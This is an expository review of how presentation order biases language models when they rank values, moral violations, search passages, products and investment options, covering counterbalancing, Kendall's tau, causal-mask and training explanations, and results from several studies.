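# Position and order bias when language models rank values and preferences

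## What a ranking prompt measures and how presentation order enters

Researchers who want to know what a language model favours often give it some values, outcomes or courses of action and ask it to choose among them or put them in order. This is called preference elicitation. It usually produces a ranking, such as honesty above kindness and kindness above freedom, which researchers then compare with rankings from other models or from people.

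A ranking prompt has to list the items in some order, called the presentation order, and the model's answer depends partly on that order. An order effect is any change in the answer caused by changing only the presentation order. When order effects are large, the ranking reflects both the model and the presentation order, and a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone how much each contributed.

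### How a model comes to produce a ranking

Most of the formats come from search. A search engine typically finds a rough list of documents with a method that takes little compute, and a language model then reranks them, which means reordering them by relevance to the query. *InsertRank* (2025) sorts the methods by how many items the model handles at a time. In listwise ranking, the model receives all the items at once and returns them in order. In pairwise comparison, it is given two items and picks one, and the researcher builds a ranking from many such picks. In setwise ranking, a more recent format, the model picks the best of a small set, the researcher removes the winner, and the model picks again from the rest. In pointwise scoring, the model receives one item per prompt and returns a number, so the items have no presentation order within the prompt. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*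 (2025) rates sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise, medium for pairwise and high for listwise methods. These ratings are a fair first expectation, though the formats also differ in how much compute they need and in what they can reveal.

The prompts are short. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025), the listwise prompt tells the model to "rank objects based on their relevance to a particular context" and return a list. The pairwise prompt offers object 1 and object 2 and allows the answer "none" if neither is preferable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the wording "Which is more important to uphold", followed by two values, to compare 16 values in pairs. It counts ordered pairs, so "honesty or freedom" and "freedom or honesty" are separate questions, and the total is 16 × 15 = 240. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the model sees two descriptions of the state of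 the world, marked Option A and Option B, and must reply with the letter of the one it would prefer.

A model could rank the same items differently by relevance, importance and preference without contradicting itself, because these are different questions. The level of abstraction also matters. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), most models did not treat safety as extremely important in marketing or streaming when asked about it in the abstract, but safety gained high priority when the models ranked concrete software requirements. This shift is not an order effect, because the question itself changed.

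### Four values and a model that copies the list

Suppose a researcher lists honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom in that order, asks a model to rank them from most to least important, and gets the same order back in all fifty repetitions. The model could firmly put honesty first, or it could return any list in the order it receives it. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to present the values in a second order.

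| Order in the prompt | A model that ranks honesty first | A model that copies the list |
|---|---|---|
| honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom | honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom | honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom |
| freedom, fairness, kindness, honesty | honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom | freedom, fairness, kindness, honesty |

Asking about pairs instead of the whole list does not by itself remove the effect of order. Suppose the researcher splits the four-value list into its six pairs, always printing the earlier value first, and the model always picks the first option. Honesty then wins three comparisons, kindness two, fairness one and freedom none. This ranking matches the original list order, and it looks consistent because the picks contain no cycles. A setwise procedure produces the same ranking, since the model picks the first of the four values, then the first of the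 remaining three, and so on. If the researcher asks about every pair in both orders, however, each value wins three of its six comparisons, so all four tie.

Position lock is the term for giving the same position or letter as the answer whichever item stands there. Most real cases are less pure, with the items and their places both pulling on the answer. The pull of the place alone is the position effect: the advantage or disadvantage an item gets from where it stands in the prompt. As a simplification, suppose the model's answer reflects a score for each item, *s* = *u* + *b*, where *u* is the contribution of the item itself and *b* that of its position. If honesty always stands first and freedom always last, then

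*s*(honesty) − *s*(freedom) = [*u*(honesty) − *u*(freedom)] + [*b*(first) − *b*(last)].

The data determine only the total on the left. Any division of that total between the two brackets fits the data equally well, including the copying model's, where the first bracket is zero. Collecting more answers in the same order makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't help determine the division.

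Experimental psychologists call this a confound, an extra variable that could have produced the observed pattern. Reisberg, in *Dealing with confounds*, gives an example in which participants read 50 random letter strings and then 50 common words, each shown briefly, and recognise 30% of the strings and 65% of the words. Words may be easier to read, or participants may have improved with practice, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Reisberg's remedy is to show half the participants the words first, so that practice helps both kinds of material equally. For ranking prompts, counterbalancing means showing the items in a planned set of orders so that each item appears in each position equally often. Two orders are enough for a pair, so *Utility Engineering* swaps its two options and pools the counts. Four values need at least four orders, because reversing the list only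 moves honesty between first and last place. The researcher must then combine the resulting rankings into one, which is called rank aggregation.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Let *C* be the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. With no ties, tau is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

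Suppose one presentation order produces the ranking honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom, and another produces honesty, fairness, freedom, kindness. The four values make six pairs. Both rankings put honesty above each of the other three, and both put fairness above freedom, so *C* is 4. They disagree about kindness and fairness, and about kindness and freedom, so *D* is 2. Tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. For the copying model, the two rankings in the table disagree on all six pairs, so tau is −1.

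With only four values, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 1/3. Two random rankings of four values match one time in 24, so a single tau of 1 is weak evidence of stability. A tau below 1 doesn't establish an order effect either, because many models answer with some randomness and can return different rankings for an identical prompt. The researcher needs repeated runs in the same order to know how much disagreement to expect from randomness alone.

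### Early places, late places and letters

A position effect is called a primacy effect if it favours items shown early and a recency effect if it favours items shown late. Survey researchers used both terms long before anyone polled a language model. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people answering by telephone more often choose options they hear late in a list, while people filling in a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top.

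The closest human precedent for a value-ranking prompt is an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*. Respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and named the three most desirable. Two-thirds saw the standard card and one-third saw the list reversed. Honesty was among the top three for 65.7% of respondents when it was listed third, and for 48.4% when it was listed eleventh. Good manners dropped from 26.4% when listed first to 10.1% when listed last, which took it from fifth place in the overall ranking to eleventh, while being considerate rose from sixth to third.

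Honesty still came first on both cards, despite a shift of 17 percentage points, and sound judgment came second. Qualities further down changed places. Krosnick and Alwin attributed the primacy effect partly to satisficing, in which respondents settle for the first acceptable answers instead of weighing all thirteen. Consistent with this, the effect was larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. The assignment to cards was not perfectly random, since the standard-order group was better educated, but if satisficing explains the effect, the imbalance would have made it look smaller than it was.

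Order effects in models need not have the same explanation, direction or size as those in humans. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models moral dilemmas with "yes" and "no" in either order. The two Google models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. Replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels could reverse a model's lean. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale of survey questions moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contrasts this with the generally modest effects in human surveys. However, the base model was small and may be unusually susceptible.

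Options often carry letters or numbers, which introduce label bias, a tendency to choose a particular label regardless of the item it stands for. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions about research papers. Over 50 questions, the system answered D 22 times and A only 8 times. D was also the last option, so these counts could reflect a preference for the letter or for the final position. Chauhan moved the option texts between the lettered slots and took a majority vote, which counteracts both preferences but doesn't distinguish between them. To separate them, the researcher has to vary letter and position independently, for example by labeling the second option A.

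Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position usually has more influence on a model's choice. *GYROval* (2026) reviews an experiment in which removing the option letters cut a measure of uneven option choice from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, which suggests that the labels had more influence. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the label on legal multiple-choice questions. The answer probably varies with the model and the material, so researchers who need to know have to test their own prompts.

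### Items within a question and questions within a conversation

The order of successive questions is a separate variable from the order of items within one question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. The poll varied which question came first but kept each question's answer options the same. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 60% about Gore. When the Gore question came first, 57% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore.

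In a related effect, a language model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 models pairs of related questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is a game, and fixed the first answer as "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another. Changing the first answer shifted the second. A researcher who runs all six comparisons of the four values in one conversation therefore lets the answer about honesty and kindness influence the answer about honesty and fairness. Starting a fresh conversation for each comparison, as Huang did, removes this influence but not the position effects within each comparison.

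The order of questions also matters when a single prompt contains many of them. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had a model answer a 36-item media survey as 1,144 invented respondents, three times in a fixed order and once with the items shuffled for each respondent. For some items, shuffling changed the answers more than they varied across the three fixed-order runs. The average error against the real survey fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points with shuffling.

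### Ranking without an answer key

In search, an order effect can show up as an error. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) compares the model's output with a true ranking of the passages from most to least relevant. *ResRank* (2026) also uses relevance judgments, and finds that reversing the input to its reranker lowers average quality on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, by more than 6 points.

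There is no correct ranking of honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom to check a model's answer against. A model that puts freedom first might do so under every presentation order, or only when freedom is listed first, and a single run with freedom listed first would look the same in both cases. Bias can stay hidden even when there is an answer key. Chauhan's system scored an unremarkable 84%, and the bias was visible only in how often it chose each letter, because the correct answers were probably spread about evenly over A to D. A value study that always lists honesty as option A can't use this check, since a surplus of A's might reflect a real preference for honesty.

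Researchers can test whether a model's rankings are consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. They take no position on which ranking a model ought to hold, and they accept that rankings may reasonably vary with the content of the cases. But they count it as a defect when a ranking changes only because the two options trade places. Huang makes a similar point about comparisons, arguing that an apparent difference in values means little if an equivalent format would reverse it.

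Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness. A model could put honesty first in all 24 possible orders because of some quirk of the word, and reordering would never expose it. Where an answer key exists, a good overall score does not guarantee that any particular pair will keep its ranking when the list is reordered. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that recommendation rerankers can improve on relevance without their pairwise preferences becoming stable across orders.

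## Order effects when a model reranks search results and recommendations

A faster method first picks candidates, often 20 to 100, from a large collection. The language model then reads them all in one prompt or in batches and reranks them.

To look for order effects, researchers shuffle or reverse the list, run the model again and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. If they have relevance judgments or user ratings to check against, they can also measure whether the ranking got worse. Most use nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of the score, each relevant passage in the top ten adds 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) to a sum, where *i* is its place in the ranking, and the total is divided by the highest possible sum. With a single relevant passage, nDCG@10 is 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower.

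### Reversing lists of films and books

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (2023) reported that rearranging the candidates changes a language model's recommendations, but usually not those of a conventional recommender. Bito, Ren and He (2025) measured the size of this change in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on user ratings from MovieLens and Amazon Books. To build each list of 10, 20 or 30 candidates, they sorted the catalogue by popularity, cut it into equal bins and drew one item from each. They then found a user who had rated at least three of the candidates and counted that user's three favourites among them as the right answers. Each prompt named some items the user had liked, listed the candidates and asked the model to rank them all.

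The model ranked each list twice, first with the items in a random order and then with that order reversed. The experiment also tested a setwise procedure, in which the model names one item at a time. The table gives the average tau between the two rankings.

| Candidates | MovieLens, whole list | MovieLens, one at a time | Amazon Books, whole list | Amazon Books, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
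| 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The share of pairs that swap places is (1 − tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.67 on ten films means that about 7 of the 45 pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.47 on thirty films means that about 115 of 435 did. Individual lists varied a good deal around these averages, with standard deviations near 0.2 for the whole-list prompts.

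Some of this disagreement comes from randomness in the model's answers, and a side experiment by Bito and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. In one condition, they alternated popular and obscure titles in ten-item lists and left the lists unshuffled, so the model received the same prompt several times. Rankings from identical prompts agreed with a tau of 0.90, while reversing the lists lowered it to 0.63. They regard the 0.90 as artificially high. It does overstate stability across orders, but it is a good baseline for noise. These values mean that randomness flips about 5% of pairs and reversal about 18%. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* removed the randomness by reading the rankings from the model's token probabilities, and the average tau between rankings of shuffled 25-item lists was still only 0.58 to 0.70 for three smaller models.

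Popularity made little difference to tau, which stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 whether the ten films were hits or obscure. Asking for one item at a time made the rankings more stable but not reliably better. With thirty books, the score for the top five places fell from 0.52 to 0.42.

These figures also don't show which positions the model favoured. Bito and colleagues report an average tau of about 0.2 between the prompt order and the output order for ten items, but they seem to have averaged absolute values. Unrelated orders of ten items would also give an average of about 0.2 when calculated that way.

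### What shuffling does to the quality of a ranking

A model can change a ranking without making it worse, for example by swapping two equally good films. In search, though, shuffling the input usually lowers quality somewhat. The reranker in *ResRank* received its passages from BM25, a keyword-matching method that already puts many relevant passages near the top. Shuffling those passages lowered average nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, by about 0.03, roughly half the drop from reversing them. The effect varied by dataset. Reversal cut the score from 0.395 to 0.265 on Touché, a set of queries about controversial questions, while on the Covid dataset random order gave the best score.

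In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model saw the whole remaining pool of up to 100 passages, named the best and the worst, and repeated this until it had ranked everything. Reversing or shuffling the pool lowered nDCG@10 for all three models, by as much as 0.131 for Llama 3.1 8B. Five repeated runs in a fixed order gave identical average scores to four decimal places, so randomness can't explain the drop. When the running numbers 1, 2, 3 were replaced with numbers unrelated to position, two models improved slightly and one got slightly worse, so the labels weren't the main cause either.

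A drop in quality after shuffling could come from position bias, or the model may have been sensibly using BM25's order as evidence of relevance. Shuffling removes that evidence, and reversing the order makes it misleading.

Candidate order has little effect on some rerankers. *Glance* (2026) scored 20 candidates for each of 100 scientific queries in five orders, and average nDCG@10 ranged only from 0.678 to 0.693. In 91% of cases, the reranker put the same passage first as it did when given the candidates in BM25's order. Yet one passage's estimated probability of relevance changed by 0.36 between orders.

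Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that average ranking quality can hide large changes caused by the order of the candidates. They had models score each passage and kept the passages above a cutoff, as a search system does when it decides what to pass to the next stage. Five versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different method, had nearly equal nDCG@10, from 0.449 to 0.459 over 18 collections. They then shuffled the candidates and measured the overlap between the kept sets, which is the number of passages kept under both orders divided by the number kept under either. The overlap ranged from 0.66 for the least stable version to 0.84 for the most stable. GPT-5.4 had better ranking quality than all five, at 0.468, but its overlap was 0.71.

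This is because nDCG@10 barely changes when two similarly good passages swap places, but the swap can change which one makes a cutoff. In a related test before any of this training, the model picked the best of several written responses. For 65% of the prompts, its top choice was right under some of ten random orders and wrong under others.

### How a model that reads left to right treats places differently

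*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* proposes that the position effect in rerankers comes from the model's architecture and from training data in which the relevant passages are mostly near the top of the list. The architectural source would affect more tasks, because it would apply to any list in any prompt.

Most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the tokens in the prompt. A fixed rule called the causal mask limits this mixture to the token itself and the tokens before it.

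Suppose a list of values begins with "honesty" and ends with "freedom". The model processes "honesty" before it reaches the other values, so its internal representation of that word contains nothing about them. Its representation of "freedom" can draw on the whole list. If the researcher swaps the two words, "honesty" is the one whose representation can draw on the whole list.

This asymmetry grows with depth, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved. A toy case with three tokens shows why. Let each token spread its attention evenly over everything it is allowed to see. After one layer, the last token holds one third of each token's content. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but the middle token now consists half of the first token, and the last token one third. The first token's share therefore becomes

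1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or about 0.61.

The model predicts its next word from the last token, so these shares describe how much each place can influence the answer. The left half of the table extends the calculation to three layers.

| Layers | First (attention only) | Middle | Last | First (half kept) | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
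| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Wu and colleagues showed that, with attention alone and some bounds on the model's weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave that way, because other parts of the architecture favour later tokens. A residual connection adds each layer's result to what the token already held, so a token keeps much of its own content. Positional encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, commonly weaken attention to distant ones.

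Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in one model in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. The mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and distance-weakening encodings shift it towards late ones. The resulting pattern is often U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle. The right half of the table shows this for the toy case when each token keeps half of its own content in every layer. From the second layer on, the middle has the smallest share. Real models mix in different proportions at different layers, and the researchers estimated those proportions from the models themselves. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

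Experiments had already shown the U shape in 2023, when researchers found that models retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end, a finding that became known as "lost in the middle". Researchers still dispute how much of it comes from architecture. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the one item among eight that matched a query, with the match equally likely to be in any position. The networks still did better when the answer came first, and this advantage grew with more layers, so architecture alone can produce a preference for early positions. But a U shape appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position. Herasimchyk and colleagues derive the U shape from the architectural forces, though they measured it in already trained models.

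The theory predicts how strongly each position influences the output, but not whether that influence favours the passage placed there. A passage that gets a lot of attention may rise because the model detects that it is relevant, or fall because the model detects that it isn't. Even if the theory predicted influence perfectly, experiments would still be needed to show whether a given position raises or lowers a passage's rank.

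### What training on sorted lists teaches

Researchers often fine-tune a model for reranking by training it further on example lists labeled with the correct ranking. These lists usually come from a retriever that has already sorted them. Suppose the most relevant passage comes first in 60% of the examples. A model that always ranks the first passage highest would then get the top result right 60% of the time without using the text. Training strengthens whatever makes the correct answer more probable, so the model learns to favor the first passage as well as to judge the text. When it later reranks a list in random order, it still favors whichever passage comes first.

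*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 40,000 training lists in which passages near the top were more often relevant. The researchers trained one version on the lists as they were and a second also on random shuffles. For a third, they shuffled each list, divided it into groups and rotated the groups, so that every passage appeared in many parts of the list. They tested all three on lists in the retriever's order and on shuffled lists. The scores are average nDCG@10 over ten datasets, multiplied by 100.

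| Training lists | Tested in the retriever's order | Tested in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order only | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffles | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced positions | 51.9 | 51.9 |

On shuffled lists, the version trained only on sorted lists scored lower than the retriever's original ranking, which scored about 43. A second test placed the relevant passage in each of 20 positions in turn. The score of the version trained only on sorted lists fell steeply from the first position to the last. Random shuffling reduced the fall, and balanced training left the least variation.

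Balancing had a drawback when the relevant passage came early. The final system, which combined balanced lists with a correction to the training objective, scored below one competing reranker when that passage was in one of the first three places, and below two others when it was in one of the first four. A model that favours early passages looks very good when the relevant passage comes early, which it usually does with a decent retriever.

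The comparison is strong evidence that training data is a cause of the order effect, because the order of the training lists changed while the architecture stayed the same. It does not test the architectural cause, for which the researchers rely on earlier work. Architecture could still matter despite the flat result in the last row, since balanced training may have taught the model to offset a built-in bias. The comparison does show that training can largely remove the effect on average quality, whatever its cause. Changing the architecture is another option. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reranker that encodes each passage separately and stays robust when the candidates change order.

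The software around a model can also introduce order effects. Listwise rerankers sometimes leave passages out of their answers, and a common fix appends the missing ones in their original order. Tied scores have a similar effect. In experiments by Frohmann and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave both candidates the same score in nearly half of the pairs. One test used the scores to select a best and a worst response. Reshuffling the responses changed the selected pair 85% of the time when the software left ties in input order, and 49% of the time when the tie-break ignored input order. The 85% figure alone would therefore overstate the model's own sensitivity to order, because the sorting code caused part of the effect.

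### Models that favour late or middle places

Training on sorted lists favours early items, and much of the evidence from search also shows a preference for them. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) summarises the 2023 recommendation study as showing that models select a relevant item more often when it comes early and much less often when it comes last. But the pattern isn't universal. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Llama 3.2 3B ranked lists of 15, 25 and 50 films without any fine-tuning for the task. Without a position effect, a film at any place in a list of 25 would reach the top five 20% of the time, but films in early places did so less often than films in later ones. The reranker in *Glance* also scored lowest when given BM25's order, where a preference for early items should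 have helped it.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) provides the clearest comparison between models. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to choose one for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and independently varying prices, ratings and promotional tags so that they could estimate the effect of position with everything else equal. All three models favoured the top row. Between two identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper one, GPT-4.1 about 2.8 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.4 times. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth.

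Strong position effects, again different for each model, remained when Allouah and colleagues supplied the products as a plain data list instead of a screenshot, so the page layout alone doesn't explain them. Telling the models to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. That switch is a good reason not to assume that the successors to these 2025 models will favor the same positions. *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models* (Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues, 2025) found that position effects vary with the topic as well as the model, even when the task is only to describe the items on a list.

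A researcher therefore can't take a correction from one model and apply it to another. Subtracting an assumed advantage for early items would worsen the ranking from a model that favours late ones.

### From relevance to values

Shopping is the closest of these tasks to ranking values, because there is no labeled correct answer for which mousepad a typical person ought to buy. In search, the text usually contains evidence for the ranking, such as when one passage answers the query and another is about something else. A prompt about whether honesty matters more than kindness contains no such evidence, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

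In the simplified score from earlier, *s* = *u* + *b*, *u* is the contribution of the items themselves and *b* is the contribution of position. Reversing a pair changes the winner only when the difference in *b* is larger than the difference in *u*. Consistent with this, Frohmann and colleagues report that when models act as judges, the rate at which a swap changes the verdict depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. For values, that gap could be small, in which case position would decide many comparisons. It could also be large. For example, a model trained to put honesty above almost everything else might rank honesty first from any position. The search experiments can't show which is the case, so their percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for values.

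The architectural cause carries over to values, since a decoder reads a list of values from left to right, just as it reads a list of passages. It is less clear how much this matters for a list of four words, because "Lost in the middle" is a finding about long inputs. The effect of list length probably carries over in some form too, although tau may fall on longer film lists because a list of thirty films contains more near-ties than a list of ten, and near-ties flip easily. A list of thirty values would have the same problem.

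The training explanation is harder to apply to questions about values, because a general chat model may not have been fine-tuned on sorted search results. Its training data includes many lists in which people put the most important item first, which could teach it a similar habit, but none of these experiments tests that.

A reranker that favors BM25's first passage is using a real, if imperfect, clue to relevance. But when a researcher lists four values alphabetically, the order carries no information about their importance, so any weight the model puts on it is error.

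## How much presentation order changes the values and preferences read from models

The most direct measurement comes from Wasson and colleagues, who asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, then swapped the two and asked again. The swap changed the result in 26 of 30 cases, but the size of the change varied widely. Two of the models usually gave nearly the same ranking both times, while the other three sometimes almost reversed theirs.

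### Seven moral principles in two orders

The violations represent seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what moral judgments rest on: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation is one sentence that people had rated for wrongness in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues arranged the sentences in six blocks from most to least severe, with one violation of each principle in every block. The most severe block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

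The seven violations form 21 pairs. For each pair, the prompt labeled the violations Situation 1 and Situation 2 and asked for the number of the worse one. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer, rather than collecting written answers. These probabilities are the same each time an identical prompt is run, so randomness can't explain a difference between the two orders.

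A model's 21 choices form a ranking only if they contain no cycles, such as authority above fairness, fairness above loyalty and loyalty above authority. The five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of choices, 36 of which formed a ranking. Only 8 also met a stricter standard, which required the model to give the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. Six of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

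In each of the 30 cases, one model judged one block in both orders. A case counted as unchanged if both orders gave the same ranking or the same cycles. Four cases were unchanged, three from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek V3.2. In two of these four, both orders gave the same cycle, so only two of the 30 cases gave the same full ranking in both orders.

This test is demanding because even if each pair had a 97% chance of keeping its winner, independently of the others, all 21 pairs would keep theirs only about half the time. Kendall's tau better measures how large the changes were. The table shows tau, calculated from the published rankings, for the 14 cases with a ranking in both orders.

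| Model | Cases with a ranking in both orders | Tau between the two orders | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.81 to 1 | 4 of 105 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 6 | 0.71 to 0.90 | 9 of 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 6 | −0.90 and −0.62 | 37 of 42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 of 6 | −0.90 and −0.71 | 38 of 42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 6 | −0.90 | 20 of 21 |

No value falls between −0.62 and 0.71. If swapping the order changes which violation a model picks, the model has picked the same position twice. Gemini, Grok and Llama picked the same position twice in 95 of their 105 pairs. In Grok's fourth block, a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel (physical care) ranked worst of the seven violations in one order and second from last in the other. The table leaves out 16 cases, 13 of them from these three models, because the choices contained a cycle in at least one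 order.

First-token probabilities measure what a model would answer immediately, and all five models ran with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before answering might give different rankings or depend less on order. Claude models are missing because their interface doesn't provide these probabilities. In every block, people had rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation, so a model that ranks physical care above loyalty may be responding to severity rather than to the principle. This doesn't weaken the finding about order, since both orders used the same sentences.

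### How averaging produced one tidy ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers before they look for a ranking. To test the effect, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities each model had given for each pair of principles, one for each combination of block and order. Four of the five models then had a ranking without cycles, while Llama still produced cycles. The four rankings were nearly the same. All put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as had most people in an earlier study, and no other principle moved by more than one place between models.

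Gemini's results for each order don't support the conclusion that models from four companies share a stable and rather human moral hierarchy, although a reader could draw that conclusion from the averages alone. In two blocks, Gemini's rankings in the two orders were close to opposites, yet its averaged ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's.

For example, suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness with probability 0.96 when honesty comes first and 0.06 when it comes second. The average is 0.51, so honesty ranks above kindness, although the model's answer depends almost entirely on position. Margins this small can produce a complete ranking if they happen to be consistent across pairs. None of the averaged rankings met the 0.9 standard.

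Averaging can also turn two good rankings into a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three items, here relabeled as values.

| Probability of preferring | honesty to kindness | kindness to fairness | honesty to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second set of answers | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

From highest to lowest, the ranking is honesty, kindness, fairness in the first set and kindness, fairness, honesty in the second. When the two sets are averaged, honesty beats kindness, kindness beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty.

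Another of their tests checks whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each answer. Only 13 of the 60 separate sets passed, but four of the five averages did. Averaging makes the test easier to pass, because an average of passing sets always passes, and an average of failing sets can pass too.

Wasson and colleagues call the tidy ranking an aggregation artefact and write that it matches none of the model's separate rankings. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders for the fourth block. The average also combined six blocks of violations with two presentation orders, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Averaging the two orders of one pair cancels a position effect that is equally strong in both, but averaging across blocks merges different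 questions, such as whether trapping cats is worse than insulting one's country and whether hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler is worse than praising a neighbouring town. The result is therefore a reason to publish the separate rankings alongside the average, and it doesn't count against showing items in both orders.

### Close calls and clear choices

Under the simplified score *s* = *u* + *b*, swapping two items should change the winner mainly when they are close. Testing this requires pairs whose gap is known to be large or small. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) built such pairs from investments. Each option had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model had to answer A or B.

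Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models three kinds of pairs, 180 of each, in both orders. In the first kind, one option had the higher return and the lower risk. In the second, the option with the higher return also had the higher risk, so the choice depended on the model's attitude to risk. In the third, both options had the same fitted utility, a score calculated with a formula estimated from the model's own choices. The score rises with return and falls with risk. For each kind, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders.

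| Kind of pair | Same position in both orders | Range across the seven models | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option plainly better | 0% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Trade-off between return and risk | 14% | 4% to 20% | 4.2 |
| Equal in fitted utility | 42% | 27% to 59% | 1.8 |

The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities, with the position effect averaged out. A value of 0 means the model is evenly split, 1.8 corresponds to about 86% against 14%, and 4.2 to about 98.5% against 1.5%. Position determined more of the answers as preferences got weaker. The models clearly preferred one option in many of the pairs with equal fitted utility, because the formula is not exact. If it were, the rate for these pairs would probably have been even higher.

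For Llama 3.1 70B, Buchanan and Foster estimated that being listed first adds about 0.59 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, and being listed second subtracts the same amount. The next table shows how this affects preferences of different strengths.

| Strength of preference for an option | Its probability when first | Its probability when second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
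| 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The position effect is the same in every row, but it changes the winner only in the top two, where the preferences are close. Order still matters in the third row if the researcher reports probabilities, since a 92% preference looks much firmer than a 77% one.

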